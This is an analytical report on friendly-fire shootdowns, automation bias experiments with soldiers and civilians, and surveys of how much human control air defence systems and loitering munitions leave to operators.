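The investigators put most of the blame on Hodges, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that he had "low situational awareness", that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. Low situational awareness describes his condition when he fired, but the hidden faults, the change of shift and the plan his crew did not understand do much more to explain it.

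Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded U.S. naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's equipment and its lack of proficiency. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists too little joint training, too little forceful backup and a lack of cohesion, but does not mention equipment. The Aviationist reports that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article describes the faults in IFF and in the E-2D's radar.

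Officials gave reporters a different account of the technology, saying that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting deficiencies in Aegis. They also described 15 new training initiatives. The spending suggests that the Navy considered the faults serious. It also supports part of Ding's argument about the Vincennes, that inquiries focus on captains while the causes lie partly in design and procurement.

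Faulty software alone was not enough to cause the shootdown. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the fighting, many with some of the same problems, but the Gettysburg is the only one publicly reported to have shot down an American jet. The captain's decision and his crew's ignorance of the fault also mattered. Working IFF would probably have prevented the attack, but a proper handover between shifts might have too.

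Hodges left the ship in January 2025. The Washington Times describes this as the end of a standard two-year tour. The Navy has not published any punishments.

### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 was approaching Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, during a Ukrainian drone attack. Something exploded near the aircraft, an Embraer 190. The pilots flew the damaged plane across the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, where 38 of the 67 people on board died.

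Kazakhstan's investigators have established much more about the aircraft than about whoever fired at it. Their preliminary report of February 2025 described punctures in the fuselage, wing and left engine, and hydraulic damage that made normal control impossible, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). The flight recorders registered two external impacts. Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash* reports that the autopilot and automatic throttle disconnected at the first impact, and that the cabin began to lose pressure eight seconds later.

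The investigators' interim statement of December 2025 went slightly further, finding that metal fragments from outside the aircraft had probably caused the damage and might be parts of a warhead. *Kazakhstan Releases Interim Findings on Azerbaijan Airlines Crash* (The Times of Central Asia, 2025) reports that the investigators could not identify where the fragments came from and found no traces of explosive on them. The investigation was still open and had no fixed end date. One working group was examining how the Russian and Azerbaijani authorities and the airline had assessed the risk of flying near a conflict. International rules bar such investigations from assigning blame, so even the final report may contain little about the missile crew.

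Russia and Azerbaijan no longer dispute the source of the missile. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin said that two missiles had exploded a few metres from the airliner, and mentioned a Ukrainian drone and a "technical malfunction" of the air defence system, according to The Insider. In April 2026 the two foreign ministries announced a settlement that included compensation. The *Joint Statement* (Azerbaijan's Foreign Ministry, 2026) attributes the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace.

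That phrase could describe a system that launched by itself, a missile that headed for the airliner instead of a drone, or a crew that fired at the airliner by mistake. These possibilities have very different implications for the debate about automation. A malfunction would also be convenient for Russia, because no one would have given or carried out a wrongful order. Russia's Investigative Committee closed its criminal case in December 2025 without holding anyone responsible. In July 2025 the Azerbaijani website Minval had published a statement attributed to a Russian battery commander, who described thick fog, communication problems and an order to fire. Nobody has publicly authenticated the statement.

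Iran blamed an operator for Flight 752, while Russia blamed a machine for Flight 8243. Both explanations draw attention away from the commanders who let airliners fly through an area where air defence crews expected an attack. Until Russia releases evidence from the battery, Flight 8243 cannot support or weaken the claim that automation causes wrongful attacks.

### When the shooter is probably another pilot

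On the morning of 2 March 2026, three days into the U.S. war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), from CENTCOM, the American command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences and announced an investigation.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed people familiar with the case who believed that at least one crewed Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. By 3 March, fire from the ground was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested a heat-seeking missile with a small warhead, fired from behind. The official and press accounts may both be right, because "air defences" can mean fighters as well as missile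 batteries.

The former pilot also explained why the mistake was puzzling. A pilot who meets an unidentified aircraft should first query it by IFF and, if it gives no friendly reply, get close enough to look. Even if the aircraft stays silent and looks unfamiliar, the pilot should not attack unless it shows hostile intent. An F-15E is hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. It was unclear whether the American jets had IFF switched on. The day before, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at a Kuwaiti port, so Kuwaiti pilots had reason to be nervous.

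The most recent case is even less clear. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran's Revolutionary Guard had been launching drones and missiles at ships and American forces. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The Pentagon announced on 6 December that it would use this phrase instead of "friendly fire". A full investigation is under way, and the military has not explained what the other crew saw or why they fired.

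| Case | Who or what fired | Basis for the attribution | Still unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18, Red Sea, December 2024 | USS Gettysburg | Navy investigation | Redacted conclusions and punishments |
| Flight 8243, December 2024 | Russian air defence system | Joint statement by the two governments | What the crew did and whether the system malfunctioned |
| Three F-15Es, Kuwait, March 2026 | Probably a Kuwaiti F/A-18 | Unnamed sources; officially "Kuwaiti air defences" | Which weapon fired and why |
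| F-16, near Hormuz, December 2026 | Another American aircraft | U.S. Central Command | Everything about the decision |

A fighter also uses automation to find targets, query them by IFF and steer its missiles, but the pilot usually does most of the identification and may be able to check by eye. If the press reports from Kuwait are right, a pilot in that position still fired on the wrong aircraft. Misidentification can therefore happen without an automated engagement system, and a wrongful shootdown is not in itself evidence that automation caused it.

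Almost all modern air defence systems use computers to track targets, so the fact that most shootdowns by ships and ground batteries involve computerised systems is not evidence that automation causes errors. If 95% of the world's batteries were highly automated and automation had no effect on errors, about 95% of mistaken shootdowns would involve highly automated batteries. To attribute a mistaken shootdown to automation, investigators need evidence from the case itself, such as an operator who accepted a wrong label, or a comparison with people who did the same job without the machine.

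All of these incidents happened during or soon after enemy attacks. The Vincennes was also in a battle when it fired on Flight 655, and the crew that shot down Flight 752 was expecting an American attack that never came. So fear of attack is at least as plausible a common cause as automation. But crews under attack also make many correct decisions, and news outlets report few of them.

### Why a count of shootdowns gives no failure rate

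American Homefront Project (2025) called accidental shootdowns rare after the Gettysburg incident and said the last one had been in 1988. That date can only be right for Navy ships, because Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Even for ships, one accident in 36 years could mean that crews are very careful, or that they seldom had reason to fire.

A failure rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number of occasions on which a crew could have made one, and it depends heavily on which occasions an analyst counts. On the night of the Gettysburg incident, the strike group also shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023.

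| The two shots at friendly jets as a share of | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Super Hornets the Gettysburg targeted | 3 | 67% |
| The strike group's reported hits and shots at friendly jets that night | 6 | 33% |
| Houthi attempts to attack since October 2023 | More than 200 | Under 1% |
| Friendly aircraft that Navy crews in the region saw as "unknown" | Not public | Unknown |

The last row comes closest to measuring the human check. It would include every friendly jet that a crew at first failed to recognise and then correctly left alone, but these decisions leave no wreckage and give a navy little reason to investigate. The same data are missing for the Kuwaiti case. About 200 American fighters had taken part in the war by 3 March, so the three losses were 1.5% of them. This is not the Kuwaiti error rate, because it doesn't count the times Kuwaiti forces saw an American jet and held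 their fire.

Comparing people and machines by their number of mistaken shootdowns can make the wrong one look more accurate if the comparison ignores how many friendly aircraft each had to judge. Suppose that in one year automated batteries wrongly shoot down four friendly aircraft and fighter pilots shoot down one. If the batteries' crews had to judge 40,000 friendly aircraft and the pilots only 1,000, the batteries' error rate is 1 in 10,000 and the pilots' is 1 in 1,000. With other totals, the batteries could have the higher rate.

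The failure rate is also hard to estimate from so few failures. The Gettysburg's two shots came about a minute apart and followed from the same misunderstanding, so they are better counted as one failure. One failure in 200 independent occasions gives an estimated rate of 0.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 36. That interval is too wide to distinguish an extremely reliable crew from a dangerous one.

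The count of failures is also incomplete. Central Command's first statement about the Gettysburg mentioned the jet the cruiser destroyed but not the one its second missile nearly hit. Aircrew had shared their accounts with squadron mates, and a third party posted them online. The investigators found that the crews were upset because they saw no action to prevent another such incident. If the first missile had also missed, the public might never have learned of either shot.

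Armed forces could fill part of this gap. Air defence systems can record tracks, as the Vincennes did. Analysts could search those records for friendly aircraft that the system failed to recognise, and count how often the crew fired, checked or waited. They would have to compare crews under similar pressure, since a quiet night and a missile attack call for different decisions. They would also need to count the real threats each crew let through, because a crew could avoid wrongful attacks by never firing.

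## Experiments on people who check a machine's advice

Nobody can repeat the night when the Gettysburg fired on its own jets, keeping the same crew but giving them a working IFF system. Experiments come closer to that kind of comparison. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a machine's advice, so differences in training, nerves and temperament tend to even out between the groups. If one group then makes more mistakes, the advice is the likely cause. The researchers also know the right answer beforehand, which removes the problem of hindsight. The U.S. Navy's research on tactical decisions under stress, which followed the loss of Flight 655, also used simulators, so that many teams could face the same ambiguous aircraft.

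The harm done by wrong advice is the error rate of people who receive it minus the error rate of people who judge the same cases alone. Several recent experiments instead compare advice from a machine with advice from a person. This shows whether people treat machines differently, but not whether they check the advice enough, because someone who trusts both advisers blindly will treat them alike.

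### Early tests in flight simulators

In the classic experiment, reported in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), people performed a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers and that half of them had the aid. The half without it did better. Students with the aid missed events it failed to flag (errors of omission) and followed recommendations that accurate instruments contradicted (errors of commission).

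This was good evidence for Bainbridge's argument that a reliable machine can make its supervisor worse at monitoring. But the students could do the task well by reading the instruments, so they had little need for the aid, unlike a Patriot crew facing a salvo of missiles.

Instead of students, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits. Some of the pilots later described seeing warning signs that they had expected but that never appeared. Such false memories matter for the inquiries too, because investigators depend on what crews remember. The crew of the Vincennes recalled the aircraft descending, which the ship's recordings contradict. The pilots' false memories suggest that people can make this kind of mistake outside battle too.

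### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran one experiment with 135 people at a university and another with 423 people online. They presented the task as a drone mission and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, a participant saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had had. After a robot gave its answer, the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

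The robot's opinions were random, but the participants did not know this. When it agreed with them, almost everyone kept their answer. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. In those cases, their accuracy fell from an initial 72% to 54% in the first experiment and from an initial 65% to 41% in the second. The robot had told participants that it was fallible and had stressed that the decision was theirs.

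The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized machine in the room was no more persuasive than a projection of it. Online, participants changed 65% of the identifications disputed by a plain machine whose advice appeared in a text box, compared with 68% for a talking humanoid. These results suggest that military software's lack of a face does little to protect users from its influence.

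Holbrook and colleagues call the result overtrust. The participants had some excuse, though. Suppose a person is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 85% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the chance that the robot is right would be:

(0.85 × 0.28) ÷ (0.85 × 0.28 + 0.15 × 0.72) = 69%

Anyone with that belief should switch. The mistake was to hold it without evidence, and participants had almost no way to discover this because they never learned whether an answer was correct. The robot disagreed with them in half of the 12 rounds, but this was weak evidence that its advice was unreliable, since an adviser who was right 85% of the time would disagree in six or more rounds about one time in five. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they are unsure and know nothing about the machine's record. Because it had no human adviser, it can't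 show that participants would have resisted random advice from a person any better.

### West Point cadets and civilians

People switched their answers much less often in a task they could check for themselves. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries whether aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look for three features of the wings and tail. In most rounds, they then heard a second opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Over-reliance on AI followed a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident.

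In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where all the features needed to check the advice were visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%.

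Half of the advice was correct, so these shares understate the risk when the AI is wrong. In rounds with wrong advice, the estimated error rates were 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), after adjusting for age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the gap between cadets and civilians is much less clear, because people weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, but they also differed in other ways. The civilians lived in nine countries and answered in 2022, while the cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit. Kahn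 and colleagues think West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Rejecting correct advice from a machine is a form of under-trust that psychologists call algorithm aversion. The published rejection rates are 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, but these figures are probably much too high. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round involved AI advice, so the 702 civilians should have produced about 1,560 easier rounds with advice. The analysis counts 1,592, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. A civilian who was right, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

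The paper's historical example of algorithm aversion is also flawed. The crew overlooked data that Aegis had on Flight 655, which is different from overruling a good recommendation. The paper instead says that Aegis correctly identified the flight as a civilian airliner and that the crew disbelieved it.

### Trainee officers behind a remote gun

Australian researchers used a task closer to a decision to fire. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) report testing 81 trainee officers in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner who controlled a weapon from a shelter 500 metres away and protected colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 short clips in which a stranger appeared. The stranger had a rifle or handgun in half of the possible scenarios and a camera or phone in the other half.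 The rule was to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those of vision AI, which detects and names objects on a screen. Neither kind had a statistically significant effect. With clear footage, the trainees decided correctly in 78.6% of cases with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with wrong ones. The researchers then darkened and blurred the footage for a second group, expecting the labels to matter more. That group decided correctly in 69.4% of cases with correct labels, 66.7% with no labels and 72.2% with wrong ones, but the differences were again not statistically significant.

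The two groups had 54 and 27 members. With groups this small, correct labels could have raised accuracy in the clear footage by up to about ten percentage points over wrong ones without producing a significant result. The experiment would probably have detected an effect as large as the one Holbrook and colleagues found, but it could have missed a smaller one that would still matter in war.

The trainees made many mistakes that the labels could have corrected. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that trainees tended to hesitate before firing, and report 96% correct decisions when the right choice was to hold fire but only 69% when it was to shoot. Their statistical model gives the opposite pattern when the label was wrong and the footage clear. It estimates a 94% chance of a correct decision about a man in military clothing with a rifle, but only 32% if he carried the camera, which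 had an unusual shape, so about two in three trainees would have shot him when he carried the camera.

The two sets of figures are consistent if 96% is the accuracy of decisions to hold fire and 69% is the accuracy of decisions to shoot. On that reading, the trainees fired in about two-thirds of the clear clips, although only about half showed a threat, and shot roughly four in ten of the harmless people. They made these errors by trusting what they saw. Most remained confident even in their wrong decisions.

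Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, suggest one reason the labels had so little effect. The briefing had told the trainees that labels might be wrong, so some may have decided to ignore them all. People may also prefer their own senses to an unfamiliar tool.

### Israeli soldiers and a copy of a targeting system

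The largest military study used a replica of a decision-support system for choosing targets. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Bruce Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, who carried out the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants were given more detailed information.

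Shereshevsky writes that the experiments found no evidence of automation bias, and that legal scholars have too often assumed it without testing it. He is right that the assumption needed a test. These soldiers did not give the machine special authority, and they became warier of it as the stakes rose, contrary to what many critics expected.

However, this comparison of two sources does not show how carefully the soldiers examined either one. An officer who approves 90% of a colleague's proposals and 80% of a computer's without reading any of them shows algorithm aversion in this sense, but provides no useful check. The fear that operators merely rubber-stamp targets is about how many bad proposals they catch, which a lower approval rate for the machine does not measure.

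Research on officers' attitudes is less direct evidence of how well people check a machine's advice. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a hypothetical system at once, to find out what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Their answers can predict which systems officers would welcome, but not whether they would notice a false track. In the Australian experiment, self-reports differed from performance. Participants reported in 45% of answers about wrong labels in the blurred clips that the labels had a negative influence on the decision, but the decisions showed no measurable harm.

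### Why some people defer and others refuse

The results conflict less than they seem to, because participants had very different evidence of their own and the researchers made different comparisons.

| Experiment | What people could check the advice against | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka and colleagues | Accurate instruments | Aid or no aid | People without the aid did better |
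| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of a brief image | First and second answers | Most answers changed when the robot disagreed |
| Kahn and colleagues | The visible shape of an aircraft | Cadets and civilians | Cadets followed wrong AI advice less often |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Live-looking video | Correct, wrong or no labels | No significant effect |
| Shereshevsky | Information about the proposed strike | Software or human officers | Fewer approvals for the software |

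People seem to rely on a machine when they have little other information. In the first of the two robot experiments, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had rated their initial confidence at 66% on average, compared with 49% for those who changed it. The Australian trainees could see the stranger for themselves and felt sure. An air defence operator, who looks at a labelled symbol and has seconds to question it, is closer to the participants in the robot experiments, while a gunner watching a good camera is closer to the Australian trainees. If this explanation is right, the same officer could trust a machine too much in one job and too little in the other.

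Uncertainty does not explain everything, because the students in the flight simulator missed events even though their instruments were accurate. They were monitoring for something to go wrong, whereas the trainees had to look at every stranger and decide. People have a reason to stop looking when an aid is supposed to alert them, but not when it labels an object they are already examining.

People's choices also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Participants in both robot experiments were less likely to change their minds when they had first identified civilians than when they had first identified enemies. The Israeli soldiers were more reluctant to rely on software when many bystanders might die. Both findings suggest that people hesitate to kill on a machine's advice. The trainees who shot strangers who were carrying cameras had a competing reason to fire, since they were protecting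 colleagues. A crew that believes a missile is heading for its own launcher has an even stronger reason to fire.

Experience does not reliably protect people from wrong advice either. The cadets resisted it better than civilians, but professional pilots still made automation errors, and wrong computer advice has made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate. Experts can recognise a bad recommendation more easily, but they have often also seen the machine be right many times. The cadets had no such history with the AI in their experiment. Their skill at the task and their knowledge of AI do not explain their advantage, because neither predicted errors in a model that controlled for the other differences.

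### Which remedies helped

The military evidence is most direct for explanations, but it is ambiguous. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reports that they reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. A gap between approval rates for strikes proposed by software and by human officers can close because soldiers approve more of the software's strikes or fewer of the officers'. Approving more of the software's strikes is an improvement only if they are the right ones to approve. According to a reader's summary below Schneier's post, participants saw the supporting data only in the second experiment. If so, the effect comes partly from comparing two experiments, which is weaker evidence than randomly assigning explanations within one.

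A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make people engage with a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In air defence, for example, the explanation "hostile because it is fast and descending" helps an operator who can check the speed and height separately, but only makes the label more convincing to one who can't.

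Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when they were told the adviser was well tested, compared with 4.6% otherwise. Young civilians barely reacted to the description. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration, but the cadets were responding sensibly to a false description. A displayed confidence figure can help only if it is accurate for the conditions the crew is facing, which was the problem with IFF on the Gettysburg.

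Both teams warned participants that the machine could make mistakes, but the results differed. Participants in the robot experiments followed random advice anyway, while the Australian trainees seemed to ignore the labels. Neither team withheld the warning from a comparison group, so its effect is unknown.

A popular proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. In the robot experiments, participants answered first and could look at the image for as long as they wanted, yet most still gave up their first answer when the robot disagreed. This shows that neither deciding first nor a delay is enough when the person has no new evidence to examine. Either may still help, since people who saw the advice first might have done even worse. In air defence, where identification may take most of a minute, a forced pause would also take time the crew could use for a radio call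 or a second query.

Dobos and colleagues, citing the engineer Mary Cummings, discuss "moral buffering", in which a person who defers to a machine can feel less responsible for the outcome and may therefore defer too readily. Imposing accountability ought then to help, but it made no significant difference when Mosier and colleagues tested it on their pilots. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. That may be because careful people both feel responsible and check their instruments, in which case threatening punishment would not make the others careful.

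In another aviation experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found a clearer benefit from training about automation bias, which reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. Pairs of people did no better than individuals at avoiding either kind of error, which weakens the case for just adding a second operator.

Alberdi (2009), writing about computer aids in health care, offers a reason why training has limits. Several mechanisms besides excessive trust can produce the errors attributed to "over-reliance", a term that implies people could choose to trust the machine less. For instance, an operator may miss an unflagged object because the alarm has changed where they look, and telling them to trust the machine less would not correct that.

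Trainers can also let operators experience the machine's mistakes. In laboratory studies of supervisory control, a failure changes how people use an aid more than a run of good performance does. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, in which people made more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Deliberate errors in a simulator could recreate some of that variation without making the real system worse. But operators may learn to distrust a machine that is usually right, a danger Bainbridge saw in staged failures. A fair test of such training would therefore measure how many false labels crews caught, how many real threats they let through and how many seconds they spent checking.

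### What a short session cannot reproduce

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their survey, and the Australians took about 20 minutes. No participant had been awake all night or had watched an empty sky for weeks. Errors of omission should be most common after long, uneventful monitoring like that. The West Point experiment could not measure these errors, because participants could revise an answer only if they received advice.

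Researchers also have a practical reason to make the machine wrong far more often than an army would accept. If it erred once in 100 recommendations and each person saw 12, then 250 participants would meet only about 30 errors between them. Random advice solves that problem but creates another. Suppose correct advice raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 40. The average effect depends on how often the machine is wrong:

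| Share of advice that is wrong | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% | −15 points |
| 20% | 0 |
| 5% | +7.5 points |

The same aid looks dangerous in the laboratory but useful in the field, even with the same users. Each error would probably do more harm as errors became rarer, because people would check the advice less. With only 5% of the advice wrong, the average gain would shrink to 6 points if wrong advice lowered accuracy by 70 points instead of 40. The aid would still help overall, but users would miss almost all of its errors.

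Enemies were also far too common in these experiments. Half of the images in the robot experiments and about half of the Australian clips showed enemies, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 rarely faced real threats. Participants who see an enemy about half the time have little reason to expect that an alarm is false.

The lack of real danger could distort the results in either direction. Cadets who risk nothing may give advice less thought than an officer who could kill a planeload of people. But they also don't fear that a missile will kill them first. They work alone, with no commander ordering them to trust the system, as the Army had trained its Patriot crews to do. Kahn and colleagues note that such procedures could cause wrongful attacks even if no individual operator was biased.

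In the robot, West Point and Australian experiments, researchers scripted the advice so they could control when it was wrong, rather than using a working AI model. Current models can produce plausible errors and, unlike a fixed label, generate arguments for them. A more realistic test would give serving crews long, mostly uneventful watches in a simulator, with rare false tracks and a current model's explanations. If some crews, chosen at random, saw the same tracks without the machine's classification, the difference in wrongful attacks would measure the classification's effect.

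## Surveys of weapon systems: how the operator's role has changed

In war, how much the machine does and how long a person has to check it depend on which weapons an army has bought and how it configures them. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two scholars of international relations, tried to trace this from public sources, cataloguing 28 air defence systems in a 2021 study and 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). From the two surveys, they argue that armed forces have come to accept a smaller role for the operator without ever openly agreeing to it.

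### What the catalogues record

Neither catalogue is a random sample. For air defence, Bode and Watts chose 11 close-in systems, which protect a ship or base at short range, 11 longer-range area defence systems, and six systems for intercepting ballistic missiles. They wanted designs from the 1970s onwards and from the countries that lead in autonomous weapons. They deliberately included two systems that campaigners had considered acceptable, Phalanx and Iron Dome, and three that had shot down airliners: Aegis, Buk and Tor-M1. The United States and Russia built 12 of the 28. Bode and Watts left out Russia's A-135 missile defence system because they found almost no public information about its automation.

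Each entry covers the system's maker, users, history, range, targets, upgrades and automated functions. Nobody publishes a measure of human control, so the two researchers used the system's reaction time in automatic mode and the number of targets it can handle at once as substitutes.

The loitering munitions come from 10 countries, and eight of the munitions are Israeli. Some had been used in combat in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh or Ukraine, while three never entered service. The survey excludes weapons used by armed groups. Russia has fired large numbers of the Iranian Shahed-136 at Ukraine, but the survey also excludes it, partly because it flies to stored coordinates and may not count as a loitering munition.

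Watts and Bode relied on manufacturers' brochures, government documents, news reports and earlier databases for both catalogues, and also used social media for the second. In *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (2023), they warn that they have neither used these weapons nor watched anyone test them. They call their entries indicative and do not claim to know whether any army has switched on the automated features they list.

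### Faster systems and more targets

Close-in systems were developed to defend ships against missiles that flew low over the water, to which existing defences reacted too slowly. Egyptian boats had sunk the Israeli destroyer Eilat with such missiles in 1967. France's Crotale entered service in 1978, the Soviet AK-630M in 1979 and the American Phalanx in 1980. Armed forces still use modernised versions, which can run in manual or automatic mode. By 2017, manufacturers had built more than 850 Phalanx systems for over 20 countries.

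Later upgrades mostly made the systems faster and let them engage new kinds of target. New algorithms reportedly helped the Dutch-built Goalkeeper to detect targets sooner, time its shots better and switch between targets faster. Patriot became operational in 1985, and new software soon allowed it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, a task Hawley considers too fast and complex for direct human participation. Patriot can now reportedly track 100 targets and guide nine missiles. A crew that divided its attention equally among 100 targets would have 0.6 seconds per minute for each. Designers of an Indian missile defence system have said it is so automated that a person might be needed only to abort an interception.

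Bode and Watts see a gradual loss of human control over successive software updates. Their evidence for growing speed and capacity is better than their evidence that upgrades introduced automatic firing, because Patriot's 1987 manual already included an automatic firing mode. Later upgrades widened the range of threats that Patriot could meet in that mode, which changed the crew's work but did not replace a gunner with a computer.

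Some upgrades also give the operator more information to judge with. Thales, which makes Crotale, says that an infrared camera lets the crew see whether an object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, whereas radar shows only that something is there. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had no second source like this to check against the radar.

### How six seconds turn a decision into a veto

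Bode and Watts found reported reaction times of about six seconds for five close-in systems (Crotale, Goalkeeper, Kashtan-M, Pantsir-S1 and Rapier). This is the time from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. The figure for Russia's longer-range S-400 is nine to ten seconds. A subsonic missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 1.8 kilometres in six seconds.

An operator who has to notice a track, understand it and decide will often not finish in the time available. The weapon then holds fire if it needs the operator's approval (in the loop), but fires if the operator has only what Bode and Watts call a "time-restricted veto" (on the loop).

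Suppose, using invented numbers, that operators are right in 90% of the judgements they reach and do nothing when they can't reach one. If a longer time window raises the share of tracks they judge from 10% to 95%, the share they judge correctly rises from 9% to 85.5%.

| Tracks judged in time | Rule | False targets attacked | Real missiles not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fire only if approved | 1% | 91% |
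| 10% | Fire unless vetoed | 91% | 1% |
| 95% | Fire only if approved | 9.5% | 14.5% |
| 95% | Fire unless vetoed | 14.5% | 9.5% |

The same operators produce similar results under either rule when they have enough time, but when they have very little, the default determines almost every outcome. If a captain insisted on considered approval in the short window, the weapon would not engage nine out of ten missiles. In practice, the crew would either switch to automatic or learn to approve without judging, which would protect a friendly aircraft no better than automatic mode.

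The important decision therefore comes earlier, when someone chooses to turn on the automatic mode. That person may have minutes or hours to find out whether friendly aircraft are nearby and whether an attack is likely. But these conditions can change while the mode stays on.

The six-second figure is limited as evidence of what crews experience because it gives the fastest a machine can act, and sellers have an incentive to advertise the lowest number they can. A ship's other radars may also have detected the threat much earlier. The operator who shot down Flight 752 took 45 seconds, although his Tor-M1 could reportedly react in eight. Bode and Watts could not find an exact reaction time for Patriot.

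A specification also leaves out how a navy uses the weapon. In 2014 Lord Astor, a British defence minister, told Parliament that a person had to authorise the release of weapons even with Phalanx. His wording leaves open whether he meant each burst of fire or only the decision to switch on automatic mode, which gives a person much less control.

### Three ways to pick a target from the air

Loitering munitions give their operators more time, and the catalogue shows at least three ways of dividing the work.

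The Israeli company IAI developed the first type, Harpy, in the 1980s and 1990s to destroy the radars of air defence batteries. Before launch, its crew sets the area to search and the radio frequencies to look for. Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours and dives on a radar whose signal matches, so people choose the kind of target and the area, but the machine chooses the individual radar. This makes Harpy the standard example of an autonomous weapon, a weapon that selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human action. It does not need a link to an operator to do this, so it can still attack if the link is lost. The enemy has more power to stop the attack than the crew does, because Harpy can break off and resume circling if the radar goes silent. According to Watts and Bode, a newer model that fails to find its target can attack a second one or crash in an area chosen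 beforehand.

Harop, from the same company, carries a camera and has a two-way link. Its operator can choose the search area, redirect the aircraft in flight, pick a target on the video, and call off the attack. IAI says that after calling off an attack, the operator can send the same Harop at a target again. Without the link, nobody can pick a target on the video. During the dive, Harop tracks the chosen target itself, so losing the link then might not stop the attack, but the operator could no longer abort it.

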